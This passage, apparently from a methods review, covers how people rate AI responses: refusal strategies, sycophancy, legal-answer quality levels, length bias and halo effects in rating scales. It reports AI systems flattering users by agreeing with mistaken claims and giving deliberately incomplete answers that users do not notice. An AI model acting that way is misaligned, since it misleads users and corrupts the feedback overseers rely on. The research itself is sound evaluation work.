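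The 480 participants each judged eight responses on 7-point scales, for a total of 3,840 evaluations. Before each evaluation, they read a motive to imagine having. For a question about vaccines, for example, they imagined being either a medical student or someone writing a speech that falsely called vaccines harmful. Participants did not see the instructions that GPT-4o had received. The table shows how many points lower each strategy scored than full compliance, which scored between 5.4 and 6.0.

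| Strategy | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Ethical appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.63 | −2.36 |
| Refusal with explanation | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.10 | −1.45 |
| Redirection to a safer topic | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.77 | −1.71 |
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.94 | −0.62 |

The study did not hold quality equal, and it hardly could with these strategies, because "I can't answer that" contains no information about vaccines while full compliance answers the question. The missing answer could account for most of the 3.68-point loss in helpfulness. The comparison between the two plain refusals is cleaner, since neither gives the user what they asked for. Adding an explanation recovered 0.6 points of helpfulness and 1.5 points of transparency. Even this comparison does not hold quality fully equal, because some users will find the explanation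 useful.

Partial compliance was rated well partly because participants found it hard to recognise. They rated it only 1.3 points less compliant than full compliance, compared with 4.2 points less for a direct refusal. A deliberately incomplete response can score well with people who do not know what it leaves out. The paper recommends partial compliance to keep users satisfied safely, but their satisfaction is poor evidence of execution quality when the strategy depends on withholding information without telling them.

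Zheng and colleagues report that the user's motive had a negligible effect on ratings, but this is true only on average, because opposite effects on different responses cancel out. Combining the coefficients in their more detailed regression shows that a direct refusal lost 3.1 points of ethical appropriateness when the user's motive was harmless and 1.7 when it was malicious. Participants who knew the motive took into account whether a refusal was justified, which raters who see only a question and a response cannot do.

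The team also tested five reward models and GPT-4o as a judge. These often ranked partial compliance last, and several put direct refusal first when the motive was malicious. Training on such scores would discourage the kind of refusal that participants liked best.

### Agreeing with the user

Models can also win approval by telling users that they are right. Researchers call this *sycophancy* when it sacrifices truth or good advice. The main studies used no hidden instructions. The models agreed with the user more in some responses than in others, and raters could see both the user's opinion and whether the response matched it.

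Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness preferences. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A regression on these features correctly predicted which response people preferred in 71.3% of held-out pairs. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always first. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

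This analysis adjusts for quality but does not compare responses of equal quality. It relies on GPT-4 to recognise truthfulness, and the 23 features may not capture other merits. A second test compared well-written responses that confirmed a user's mistaken belief with responses that corrected it. People usually preferred the correction but sometimes chose the sycophantic response. Accuracy cannot explain those choices, but better writing might.

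Sharma and colleagues also changed the input to the reward model for Claude 2 by adding, before each response, a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers. When they used the reward model to choose the best of many responses, the results were more truthful with this added conversation than without it. A reward model's apparent preference for agreement can thus depend on the instructions in its input.

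The 2023 analysis treats agreement as one feature, whether or not the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two cases in three datasets. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response endorsed it. Its judgments of inappropriate agreement matched human judgments for about 92% of the responses the team checked. The preferred response endorsed the user's claim more often than the rejected one, but by only 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

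Much of that preference for agreement appeared where agreement was right. For valid factual claims, the margin was about 14 points in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, it fell to 3.4 points in Anthropic's data but rose to 23.4 in Chatbot Arena, while raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred less agreement. Because the two sets of claims differ in subject as well as validity, the rise in Chatbot Arena can't be attributed to validity alone, but it does suggest that Arena voters like having a doubtful moral position endorsed.

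Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that their results weaken the simple claim that people generally prefer flattery. Splitting the data by validity is an improvement, because agreeing with a correct claim is part of a good response. Within each group, however, the more agreeable response may still have been clearer or more complete. Such differences are likely in Chatbot Arena, where the two responses usually came from different models.

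### Counselling and debating strategies

Some researchers specify a strategy because they expect it to improve the response. They want to measure that improvement, and holding quality equal would remove it.

*PsyQA* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2021) collected answers from a Chinese mental-health website and labelled passages with six counselling strategies, such as reassurance, direct guidance and self-disclosure. The researchers trained one small language model on plain answers and another on answers with a strategy label before each passage. Fifteen graduate students in psychology or counselling then rated answers to 100 questions on a three-star scale. The labels raised helpfulness from 1.30 to 1.45 but coherence only from 1.54 to 1.55. Human answers scored 2.47 for helpfulness. The paper does not report that raters saw the labels, and the rating criteria do not mention strategies.

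Sun and colleagues checked adherence separately, which few studies do. A classifier classified about 78% of the sentences from the model with strategy labels as using the specified strategy. In testing, it matched human labels on only about 75% of sentences, so the true rate could be quite different. The rise in helpfulness does not show which strategies clients prefer, because the study compared a model with strategy labels to one without.

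Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SAD*, applied a similar design to arguments from a Reddit debating forum. They told models to argue with specified strategies, such as analogy, example or cause and effect, or gave them no strategy. Five graduate students with debating experience rated responses in 100 examples on a scale of 1 to 3. Specifying a strategy raised persuasiveness from 1.46 to 1.59 for Qwen3-8B, and from 1.83 to 2.24 after further training. Relevance, coherence and fluency also rose, so the gain in persuasiveness could come from better arguments, the raters' taste for analogies and examples, or both. Liu, Yu and colleagues do not report whether the students saw the strategy, so the students may also have rewarded responses for following it.

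GPT-4.1 rated a larger set of responses, with less consistent results. Specifying a strategy raised its persuasiveness scores for eight of twelve models and lowered them for four. The untrained Qwen3-8B's score fell from 3.85 to 3.72 on a five-point scale, although the students had found its responses more persuasive with a strategy.

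## Ratings when the instruction sets the intended quality

Researchers can also specify the intended quality in the instruction. They tell a model to write one excellent answer and one intermediate answer, then ask people to judge both without revealing the intended levels. If the model follows the instructions, the researchers know which answer should be rated higher, and they can test a rating method by how often it picks that answer.

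To find out whether pairwise choices measure quality better than scores do, a researcher needs to know which responses are better, and normally learns that from one of the two methods being compared. Setting the intended quality in the instruction avoids this problem. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) faced it with legal work in *JudgmentBench*. They considered using court results as an outside standard, but a strong brief can lose because the facts are bad or the judge is unsympathetic, so they constructed the quality levels themselves.

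### Thirty legal tasks at three levels

The 30 tasks come from BigLaw Bench, a private collection compiled by the legal AI company Harvey. Sixteen concern business transactions, such as revising an indemnity clause in the client's favour, and 14 concern litigation, such as drafting questions for prospective jurors. Legal experts wrote a separate rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task. Raters award points for what a good answer should contain and deduct them for faults such as invented or irrelevant material.

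Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers. Its system prompt always contained the same formatting rules, followed by a quality profile with six dimensions: analytical depth, precision about exact wording, completeness, clarity of reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. The researchers set all six dimensions to the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". They generated 50 answers per task at each level so that the results would not depend on a single unusually good or bad answer.

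A lawyer with over 30 years' experience judged the differences realistic for junior lawyers' work. As a further check, GPT-5.4 compared answers to the same task, preferring excellent to good in 69 of 100 pairs and good to intermediate in 67. Other ways of creating the levels, such as using models of different sizes, gave agreement of up to 90%, but the researchers wanted subtler differences so that pairwise choices would not be too easy.

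The raters were 51 lawyers with 3 to 35 years' experience. Eleven worked at two large US firms, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited the other 40. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level. Lawyers alternated between scoring all three answers with the rubric and choosing the better answer in each of the three possible pairs, where they could not declare a tie. They saw the task and its documents but not the instruction that set the quality profile. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

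### One lawyer's judgement and seventeen lawyers' judgement

Yang and colleagues measured success in two ways, and the pairwise choices did better on both:

| | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Mean win rate of the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks that put good above intermediate | 93% | 60% |
| Tasks that put excellent above good | 83% | 53% |
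| Tasks that put excellent above intermediate | 97% | 57% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The win rate is the share of individual judgements in which the higher-level answer was preferred or had the higher rubric total, with tied totals counting as half. Guessing would give 50%. The pairwise advantage of 12.7 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 18.6.

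To compute the rank correlation for each task, the researchers first pooled everyone's judgements. They averaged the rubric scores at each level and used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate each level's strength from the pairwise choices. They then compared the resulting order with the intended one using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. With three levels and no ties, swapping two neighbouring levels lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

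Pooling the lawyers' judgements explains why 66.9% and 0.908 can describe the same choices. About 17 lawyers judged each pair of levels on each task. If each independently picks the higher level 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 will pick it about 93% of the time. If each picks it 54.2% of the time, which is the rubrics' rate, a majority will pick it only about 64% of the time. Pooling therefore widens a gap of about 13 percentage points to about 29.

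Yang and colleagues point out that adding raters does not fix a rubric that rewards the wrong things. If the rubric gives good and excellent answers the same points, they will tie no matter how many lawyers score them.

The rank correlation is useful for ranking a few systems with many raters. The win rate is more informative for training data, where few people judge each pair. A majority of three raters as accurate as these lawyers would pick the higher level only about 74% of the time.

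Individual lawyers also often disagreed. A lawyer's choice of level matched the majority of the other lawyers in 66.2% of cases, although they had generally seen different answers from the same levels. Two lawyers picked at random agreed 55.3% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected if each lawyer independently favoured the higher level two times in three.

### What the rubrics missed

Total scores varied widely, so uniformly high marks do not explain why the rubrics failed. But when the researchers compared answers from two quality levels on a single criterion, both earned the same points about three-quarters of the time. Excellent answers scored higher than intermediate ones in 14.1% of these comparisons and lower in 10.5%.

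Deductions made little difference to the lawyers' results but a large difference to GPT-5.4's when it applied the same rubrics. Before deductions, the model gave excellent answers an average of 10.3 points and intermediate ones 9.4, but it also deducted more from the excellent answers (3.0 against 1.9), which cancelled their advantage. Without deductions, the share of tasks on which it scored excellent answers above intermediate ones rose from 37% to 83%.

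In *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, Nagl (2026) objects that nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers. Real answers also differ in which legal issues they cover, and rubrics record this well. Nagl cites Cope and colleagues' study of 205 student scripts from four US law exams. GPT-5, given the professor's rubric, produced grades that correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93, and comparing scripts in pairs with the same rubric did no better. The large gap in *JudgmentBench* may therefore be specific to its rubrics and to answers that cover much the same points. Rubrics also give reasons for a grade, which a student or developer may need more than a reliable ranking.

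### Reversing the lengths

The system prompt told the model to be concise at every quality level, but higher levels still produced longer answers. On the median task, excellent answers were 1.38 times as long as good ones and 1.99 times as long as intermediate ones. A program that always chose the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, so passing this test does not require legal judgement. The lawyers matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8, one of eight models the researchers tried as judges, matched it 89.0% of the time.

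Length and quality level almost always rose together here, so regression could not have separated them. Yang and colleagues instead ran a follow-up experiment that reversed the lengths. They kept each excellent answer and prompted the model for a new version of the lower-level one, still at the lower quality level but longer than the excellent answer by as many words as the old version had been shorter. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,400 words and the good one 1,000, the target for the new good answer was 1,800.

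Twelve of the original lawyers returned and made 300 such choices on pairs they had judged before. They had preferred the excellent answer 70.3% of the time originally, but preferred it only 43.7% of the time after the reversal. In most of the new choices, they favoured the answer the model had written to a lower standard.

To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, the researchers split it into two parts. Let L be the part that goes with length and D the part that goes with all other differences between the answers:

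$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + D + L \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + D - L$$

L is half the drop from 70.3% to 43.7%, or 13.3 percentage points. The original advantage over chance was 20.3 points, which leaves 7.0 for D. Length thus accounts for about 66% of the advantage, and the excellent answer would have won about 57% of the time if both answers had been the same length. These estimates are rough, since the 95% interval for length's share of the advantage runs from 43.5% to 94.2%.

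The calculation assumes that being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the rewriting changes only the length. The second assumption is doubtful. A model that has to write another 800 words may add useful analysis, in which case L partly measures quality. It may also add padding that lawyers dislike, in which case L understates how much they favour length.

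### Quality, or the traits that the instruction produced

Yang and colleagues reply that length may be part of legal quality, because careful legal work takes words to cover exceptions, competing interpretations and details. Completeness was also one of the six dimensions that the prompt set. On this view, lawyers who preferred the longer answer were often right.

The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the test, because lawyers who recognise good analysis and lawyers who are impressed by length will then choose the same answer. The word "excellent" changed something that affected the lawyers' choices. But as in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, nobody measured quality separately, so the original result does not show what the lawyers were responding to.

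The data suggest that quality was only part of the reason the lawyers preferred the higher level. Answers twice as long seldom earned points on more rubric criteria, though the extra words may have added depth or nuance that no rubric listed. The lawyers' preference also did not grow steadily with the difference in length, as it should have if more words meant more useful analysis. The higher level won 64.0% of comparisons in the quarter with the smallest gaps in length, 70.7% in the third quarter and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest gaps.

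The results by experience also suggest that the intended order may not be an order of legal quality. Lawyers with 4 to 7 years in practice chose the higher level 74.3% of the time, and those with 20 years or more only 55.7%. If the order reflected legal quality, the most experienced lawyers should be at least as good at recognising it. They may simply value brevity. But the senior group had only seven lawyers, so its figure could easily change with a different seven.

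A better test would set the six dimensions to different levels, because real legal work can be deep but imprecise, or thorough but unclear. Yang and colleagues tried such mixed profiles, with some dimensions high and others low, and had GPT-5.4 judge 1,500 pairs. Its pairwise choices favoured the answer with the higher average profile 58% of the time, compared with 45% for its rubric scores. No people judged these answers. If lawyers judged answers of equal length whose profiles varied one dimension at a time, the results could show which of the six dimensions lawyers respond to.

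### When scores and choices disagree

Many projects collect a single overall score instead of using a detailed rubric or pairwise choices. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both overall scores and pairwise choices for the same 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early model. Thirteen crowdworkers scored responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw the responses in pairs and chose the better one or called them equal. Both groups had the same guidelines, which listed accuracy, coherence and harmlessness and left room for personal judgement. The researchers combined three people's verdicts on each item and converted the scores into preferences, counting a response scored 5 as preferred to one scored 4.

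The two methods gave the same verdict on 40.6% of pairs. Most of the mismatches involved ties, with one method giving a tie and the other a preference on 45.0% of pairs. The methods favoured opposite responses on 14.2%. The overlap is small, since two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same proportions of ties and wins would match on about 33% of pairs.

Some of the mismatch probably comes from the raters and not from the methods. Different people did the scoring and the choosing, and Bansal and colleagues do not report how often two groups using the *same* method would have disagreed. That rate could be high, since when they compared a fourth person's pairwise choices with the combined verdict of three others, agreement was 62.7%, even with half credit where only one side had called a tie. Individual raters can also be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined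 cases where one person gave different scores to the same response to the same prompt, and attributed 57% of them to content that gave people no plausible basis for a stable preference.

GPT-3.5-Turbo judged 42,000 pairs of responses by both methods. Its two judgments disagreed on 58% of pairs, though they favoured opposite responses on only 8.9%. Differences between people cannot explain this disagreement, so the method must matter, at least for this model.

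One of the study's examples suggests that the rating method might affect people's judgments. A prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling and set a long list of rules, which both responses broke. People who scored the responses separately gave one about 4 and the other about 2, and complained about the broken rules. But two of the three people who compared the responses chose the lower-scoring one, and one of the two called the higher-scoring one "kind of boring in comparison". In this example, following the rules counted for more in the scores than in the choices. Generalising from it would be risky, because the paper's abstract describes a different contrast, in which people reward dense responses when they score and accurate ones when they choose.

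Whether people score responses or choose between them can also change which model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its pairwise choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca. People then judged the selected responses against those of an older OpenAI model. When they made pairwise choices, Alpaca's win rate rose from 33.9% to 39.2% with the reward model trained on scores, and to 45.1% with the one trained on choices. When people gave scores, the gains were 5.0 points with the first reward model and 4.3 with the second, so the one trained on choices no longer had a clear advantage.

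Later work has found strengths and weaknesses in both scores and pairwise choices. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared them on experts' judgements of aesthetic quality. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their shares of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Pairwise choices remove such differences in leniency, and the experts' individual rankings were closer to the group's with choices (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than with scores (0.71 to 0.87). This closer agreement does not by itself mean that the experts were judging the right thing.

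Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found the opposite ranking when they tested resistance to irrelevant features. They added features that language-model judges liked but that did not improve the response. This reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of preferences based on separate scores. It is uncertain whether people are as easily distracted, but the lawyers' reaction to reversed lengths suggests that such features can sway their pairwise choices too. Yang and colleagues did not repeat the reversal with rubric scores. The rubrics recovered the intended order poorly, perhaps partly because they gave the lawyers little reason to reward length.

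## Asking separate questions about quality and instruction following

Yang and colleagues asked their lawyers for one verdict per pair, so they had to infer what the lawyers were responding to from their years in practice and the lengths of the responses. Asking raters about quality and instruction following separately is more direct.

In the earlier example, the one-point gap between authoritative and cautious responses was the sum of the quality difference ΔQ and the strategy effect c. If ΔQ is 0.6 on a separate quality score, c is 0.4. The subtraction works only if the quality score reflects quality alone, which depends on how researchers word the questions and whom they ask.

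### Designing the questions

Researchers begin by defining each criterion, including what it leaves out. *SPEECHCRITIC* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), a project on judging speech, is a good example. Listeners compare two Japanese recordings with an English original. Under "audio artifacts", they count noise, glitches and similar faults, and are told not to penalise emotion, timing or pronunciation again there. Under "emotion", they judge how well a recording matches the original rather than simply rewarding more feeling.

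A study of cautious responses could do the same by instructing raters to ignore tone when they answer the quality question and factual accuracy when they answer the adherence question. Some faults affect both ratings. A cautious response that omits the warning about liver disease is both less complete and less cautious, so the guideline has to specify which question the omission counts under, or some raters will count it twice.

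Raters who judge quality should see only the user's request and the response, while those who judge adherence also need the system prompt. Hiding the system prompt from quality raters stops them from counting obedience as quality. They may then mark down a refusal that the developer required, so the guideline should cover refusals explicitly, or researchers should analyse refusals separately.

One person can answer every question, or different people can answer one each. Using a single rater costs less and shows how an individual trades quality against instruction following. Using different raters prevents one person's impression of a response from affecting both scores.

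Finally, raters who give an overall score first may answer the detailed questions in ways that justify it. Asking for the overall score last can change it, because raters have just been thinking about the criteria, as seems to have happened in Hosking and colleagues' first experiment. Leaving out the overall score avoids both problems but removes the number that the researchers wanted to explain. The cleanest way to estimate a strategy effect is probably to use three groups of raters: one gives only overall scores, another judges quality without the system prompt, and a third judges adherence with it.

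### The halo effect

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, describing the tendency to rate a person highly on every trait because of a good general impression. He had found that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were more strongly correlated than he thought plausible. Hosking and colleagues suspected the same effect when raters found more factual errors in responses shown under the wrong prompt.

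A halo biases the estimate of a strategy effect toward zero. Suppose cautious and authoritative responses are equally good, so that ΔQ is 0 and c is 1. If half of the raters' dislike of caution carries over into their quality scores, the measured ΔQ is 0.5, and the researcher concludes that c is only 0.5. If all of it carries over, the estimate of c is 0, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the cautious instruction made responses worse.

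The usual remedy is to collect scores for each criterion separately. When one person gives both scores, a misread line or a fondness for bullet points shifts both in the same direction. Having different people give them prevents one person's quirks from affecting both. A dislike that most people share is harder to remove, because it affects the quality scores no matter who gives them. Hosking and colleagues used separate groups of raters, but tone still seems to have influenced judgements of fact. Separate collection therefore does more to reduce bias in the correlation between two scales than in the average gap between two strategies.

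### Joint and separate collection in RankME

Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*, tested the remedy on programs that turn a list of facts about a restaurant into a sentence. They took 100 outputs from each of three programs and had three crowdworkers judge each output on three criteria:

- informativeness, or whether the sentence gives all the useful information in the list
- naturalness, or whether a native speaker could have produced it
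- quality, an overall judgement covering grammar, fluency, adequacy and "other important factors"

In the joint version, a crowdworker saw the facts and the sentence and answered all three questions. In the separate version, each question was a separate task, and the naturalness task did not show the facts.

The researchers also compared three scoring methods. The first was a six-point scale. The second was magnitude estimation, in which a reference sentence has a fixed number and raters give double that number to a sentence that seems twice as good. The third, RankME, adds a ranking to magnitude estimation by having raters judge all the competing sentences relative to one another. The table gives the correlations between criteria, first for joint and then for separate collection.

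| Criteria | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and quality | 0.54 → −0.01 | 0.44 → −0.03 | 0.28 → −0.04 |
| Informativeness and quality | 0.00 → 0.54 | 0.48 → 0.71 | 0.55 → 0.74 |
| Naturalness and informativeness | 0.15 → −0.18 | 0.03 → −0.07 | 0.09 → −0.08 |

Novikova and colleagues conclude that separate collection can minimise the correlations between criteria. This was true of naturalness and quality, but informativeness and quality became more correlated, which the researchers attribute to raters seeing the facts in both tasks. Naturalness and informativeness, the two specific criteria, were barely correlated even when one person scored both, so there was little correlation to remove.

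The drop from 0.54 to about zero is also suspiciously large. The quality question mentions grammar and fluency, so quality should overlap somewhat with naturalness. Raters who could see the facts may have judged quality almost entirely by whether the sentence matched those facts. Or all three programs may have written fluent enough sentences, since none of the scoring methods produced a clear ranking on naturalness.

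The experiment split the questions into separate tasks and also hid the facts from the naturalness raters, and either change could have lowered the correlation. Separate tasks with the facts visible in all of them would have shown which change was responsible.

The figures on agreement are better evidence of a halo. On the six-point scale with joint collection, the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and near 0 when their scores are unrelated, was 0.07 for naturalness and 0.02 for quality. Scores that noisy should not correlate strongly with anything. If the errors in two scores are independent, the correlation between them is

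$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

If the errors in the two scores were independent, the correlation between them could be at most about 0.04, using the intraclass correlations as the reliabilities. Even if both reliabilities were 0.2, the maximum would be 0.2. The observed correlation was 0.54, so the errors were not independent. Different raters hardly agreed about either criterion, but one rater's two scores tended to rise and fall together. A general impression of the response would produce this pattern, and so would leniency, because a generous rater gives higher scores on both criteria.

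When the ratings were collected separately, agreement on quality rose to 0.41 on the six-point scale. With RankME, agreement rose from 0.10 to 0.68 for quality and from 0.11 to 0.42 for naturalness.

*Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019) describes a competition in which the same three researchers then used this protocol. Crowdworkers ranked outputs from 20 competing programs and a baseline, five at a time. They saw the facts when ranking quality but not when ranking naturalness. The organisers dropped informativeness because the sentences the programs had learned from often left out some of the facts.

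Ranking quality and naturalness separately proved useful. Neural networks trained on example sentences generally did well on naturalness, but some hand-built programs beat some of the networks on quality. Dušek and colleagues found that networks with no mechanism for controlling content often failed to express the facts correctly. For example, if the facts given to a program describe a pub as cheap and badly reviewed, and the program writes that customers love it, the sentence reads naturally and only a rater who can see the facts will notice the error.

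### What other projects ask of raters

Several well-known projects collect more than one judgement, but few collect judgements of both quality and adherence. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's labellers gave each response an overall score from 1 to 7 and filled in yes/no fields, including one for failing to follow the correct instruction, but they did not score quality separately. NVIDIA's HelpSteer guidelines include several scores for quality but none for adherence alone.

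DeepMind's 2022 work on the chatbot Sparrow gave raters separate tasks. In one, they chose the response they preferred. In another, they tried to make the chatbot break a particular rule, then judged whether it had. The second task resembles an adherence question, because a rater can find that a pleasant response broke the rule. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University, people compare the same two responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A refusal can then be rated less helpful but more harmless than the other response. With a single choice, the rater would have to decide how much each quality matters.

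For Scale AI's *Instruction Following* leaderboard, which the company retired in January 2025, annotators judged responses against criteria before comparing them. For each of 1,054 prompts, they answered 12 yes/no questions about each response, compared two responses on a seven-point scale, and used the criteria to justify their preference. Three people did each task. Requiring a justification probably made annotators more careful, but it also gave them a reason to make their preferences match their earlier answers. A high correlation between the two would therefore be weak evidence that the criteria explain what people like.

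Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, ask only about adherence. Their benchmark tests how well language models judge instruction following, so they needed reliable human answers to compare the models with. They split each of 842 instructions into separate requirements, about five on average. One instruction asks for a meaningful sentence of at least eight words that uses no more than ten different letters, plus a list of those letters. Scripts check the requirements that a program can verify, and two college students check the rest, answering yes or no for each. A response's adherence is the share of requirements it meets:

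$$r_y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} j_k$$

where j is 1 for a requirement that the response meets and 0 for one that it does not.

This share gives every requirement equal weight, so Wen and colleagues do not use it to decide which of two responses is better. They count one response as better only if it meets every requirement that the other meets and at least one more. For example, if one response meets only the word-count requirement and the other meets only the limit on letters, neither counts as better.

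To hold quality steady, the benchmark takes all responses to an instruction from the same model, which limits differences in style and writing. Annotators then removed doubtful pairs, including those in which the responses differed greatly in style or the one that followed the instruction less closely was better written, leaving about 71% of pairs. This filtering makes the remaining labels cleaner, but it means the benchmark cannot show how raters would handle pairs in which quality and adherence conflict.

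Adherence can still be hard to judge with yes/no questions. Wen and colleagues compared people with models using F1 scores, which combine the share of cases a judge finds with the share of its findings that are right. People scored 0.92 on requirements that a response met but 0.74 on violations. The best model, Gemini-3-Pro, scored 0.68 on violations. Models also had more trouble with subjective requirements than with objective ones, and style requirements such as "Be cautious" are subjective.

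In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) come closest to separating the manner of a response from its substance. They study advice that comforts users instead of helping them, which they call goal displacement. In one example, a scared user who has lost their job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. A good response acknowledges the fear, then explains how to claim unemployment benefit and work out monthly spending. A displaced response tells the user to take time to process the news and lean on friends, but leaves out the practical steps.

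Raters give three scores from 0 to 3. Goal fidelity is how far the response advances what the user asked for. Feasibility acknowledgement is whether it deals with hard facts that stand in the way, such as an eligibility deadline. Displacement severity is how much comfort has replaced help. Raters judge it with a *deletion test*, in which they ignore every purely supportive sentence and look at what remains. If the remainder is still a complete response, the score is 0 or 1. If it is noticeably thin, the score is 2, and if almost nothing is left, the score is 3. Warmth therefore doesn't count against a response that also provides the help.

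The raters score the three criteria in a fixed order and may not revise an earlier score in light of a later one, although their first judgement can still influence their last. Ariel and Laban never average the three scores, because the combination shows what went wrong. For instance, high fidelity with low acknowledgement means the advice is useful but overlooks a deal-breaker.

Raters could adapt the deletion test to cautious responses by deleting the hedges and disclaimers and checking whether a correct dose remained. They would need to be careful, because a warning about liver disease is both a caveat and part of the answer. Ariel and Laban face a similar problem in 35 of their 230 scenarios, where the user wants only comfort. In those scenarios, they reverse the scale and count unrequested problem-solving as the fault.

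| Project | Separate questions | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Yes/no fields, including failure to follow the instruction | Score from 1 to 7 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Scores for correctness, clarity and other attributes | Comparison of two responses, after the scores |
| Sparrow | Did the chatbot break this rule? | Choice of response, in another task |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Which response is more helpful? Which is more harmless? | None |
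| Scale AI | 12 yes/no criteria | Seven-point preference, after the criteria |
| Wen and colleagues | Does the response meet each requirement? | None |
| Ariel and Laban | Three scores from 0 to 3, in fixed order | None |
| Huo and colleagues | Which recording is better on each of five dimensions, or is it a tie? | Choice of recording, before the dimensions |

### Checking that two scales measure two things

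Scores on two criteria can be strongly correlated even when raters score each one separately. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) found that correlations between human scores on different criteria varied widely in existing datasets for six kinds of task. Most pairs of criteria had correlations below 0.5. The highest was 0.76, between how interesting and how enjoyable a chatbot was. They also cite earlier work that found a correlation of 0.69 between fluency and adequacy in machine translation, and they consider this a good reason for the main annual translation evaluation's switch to a single score.

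However, the correlation of 0.69 could arise because better translation programs are better at both, or because raters let fluency influence their adequacy ratings. Low correlations are ambiguous too, since careless rating also lowers them. By the formula above, two scales that measure exactly the same thing, each with a reliability of 0.3, would have a correlation of only 0.3.

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed addressing this problem by measuring each thing with at least two methods. Measures of the same thing should correlate well even when the methods differ (*convergent validity*). Measures of different things should correlate less, even when they share a method (*discriminant validity*).

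Suppose raters score 200 cautious and authoritative responses for quality and adherence on seven-point scales. A pharmacist then checks the facts in each response, and other people check it against a yes/no list of the instruction's requirements. The table shows invented correlations from two such studies.

| Measures compared | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score and pharmacist's check | 0.60 | 0.35 |
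| Adherence score and instruction list | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Quality score and adherence score | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Quality score and instruction list | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Adherence score and pharmacist's check | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Pharmacist's check and instruction list | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In Study 1, each score is much more closely related to the outside check of the same thing than to anything else. In Study 2, the quality score is nearly as closely related to the instruction list (0.30) as to the pharmacist's check (0.35), and the two scores are far more closely related to each other (0.80) than to either check. The outside checks suggest that quality and adherence have little to do with each other in these responses, so most of the 0.80 must come from the raters, who seem to have used one overall impression to answer both questions.

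A researcher who looked only at the raters' own scores could not know this. Study 2's 0.80 could then reflect a real tendency for models that follow instructions well to answer well too. The comparison works only if the outside checks are independent. Here the pharmacist's check covers only accuracy, so a somewhat lower correlation with a broader quality score would not be a concern.

Ariel and Laban offer some discriminant evidence for their benchmark by comparing displacement with sycophancy, since both please the user at the expense of help. In one condition of a follow-up test, raters found sycophancy in 35.0% of responses and displacement in 7.5%, with little association between the two. This supports the distinction less strongly than it seems to, because displacement was so rare that the correlation between the two yes/no labels could not have exceeded about 0.39 even if every displaced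 response were also sycophantic. Their scales for goal fidelity and displacement are bound to be related, because a response with nothing left after the deletion test can hardly have advanced the user's goal.

Researchers can also change one property of a response and see which score changes. Sai and colleagues built 34 kinds of edit that each damage one criterion, such as replacing the director of *Titanic* with someone called Kate, which makes a sentence false but no less fluent. They used the edits mainly to test automatic metrics, but also asked people how much each edit would change their scores. The same method can test raters' scales. Changing 4 grams to 6 in the cautious paracetamol response should lower its quality score and leave its adherence score unchanged. Rewriting the hedges as confident statements, with the same facts and warnings, should lower adherence and leave quality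 unchanged. If each edit lowers both scores, the scales are not separate.

### When separate scores predict the overall choice

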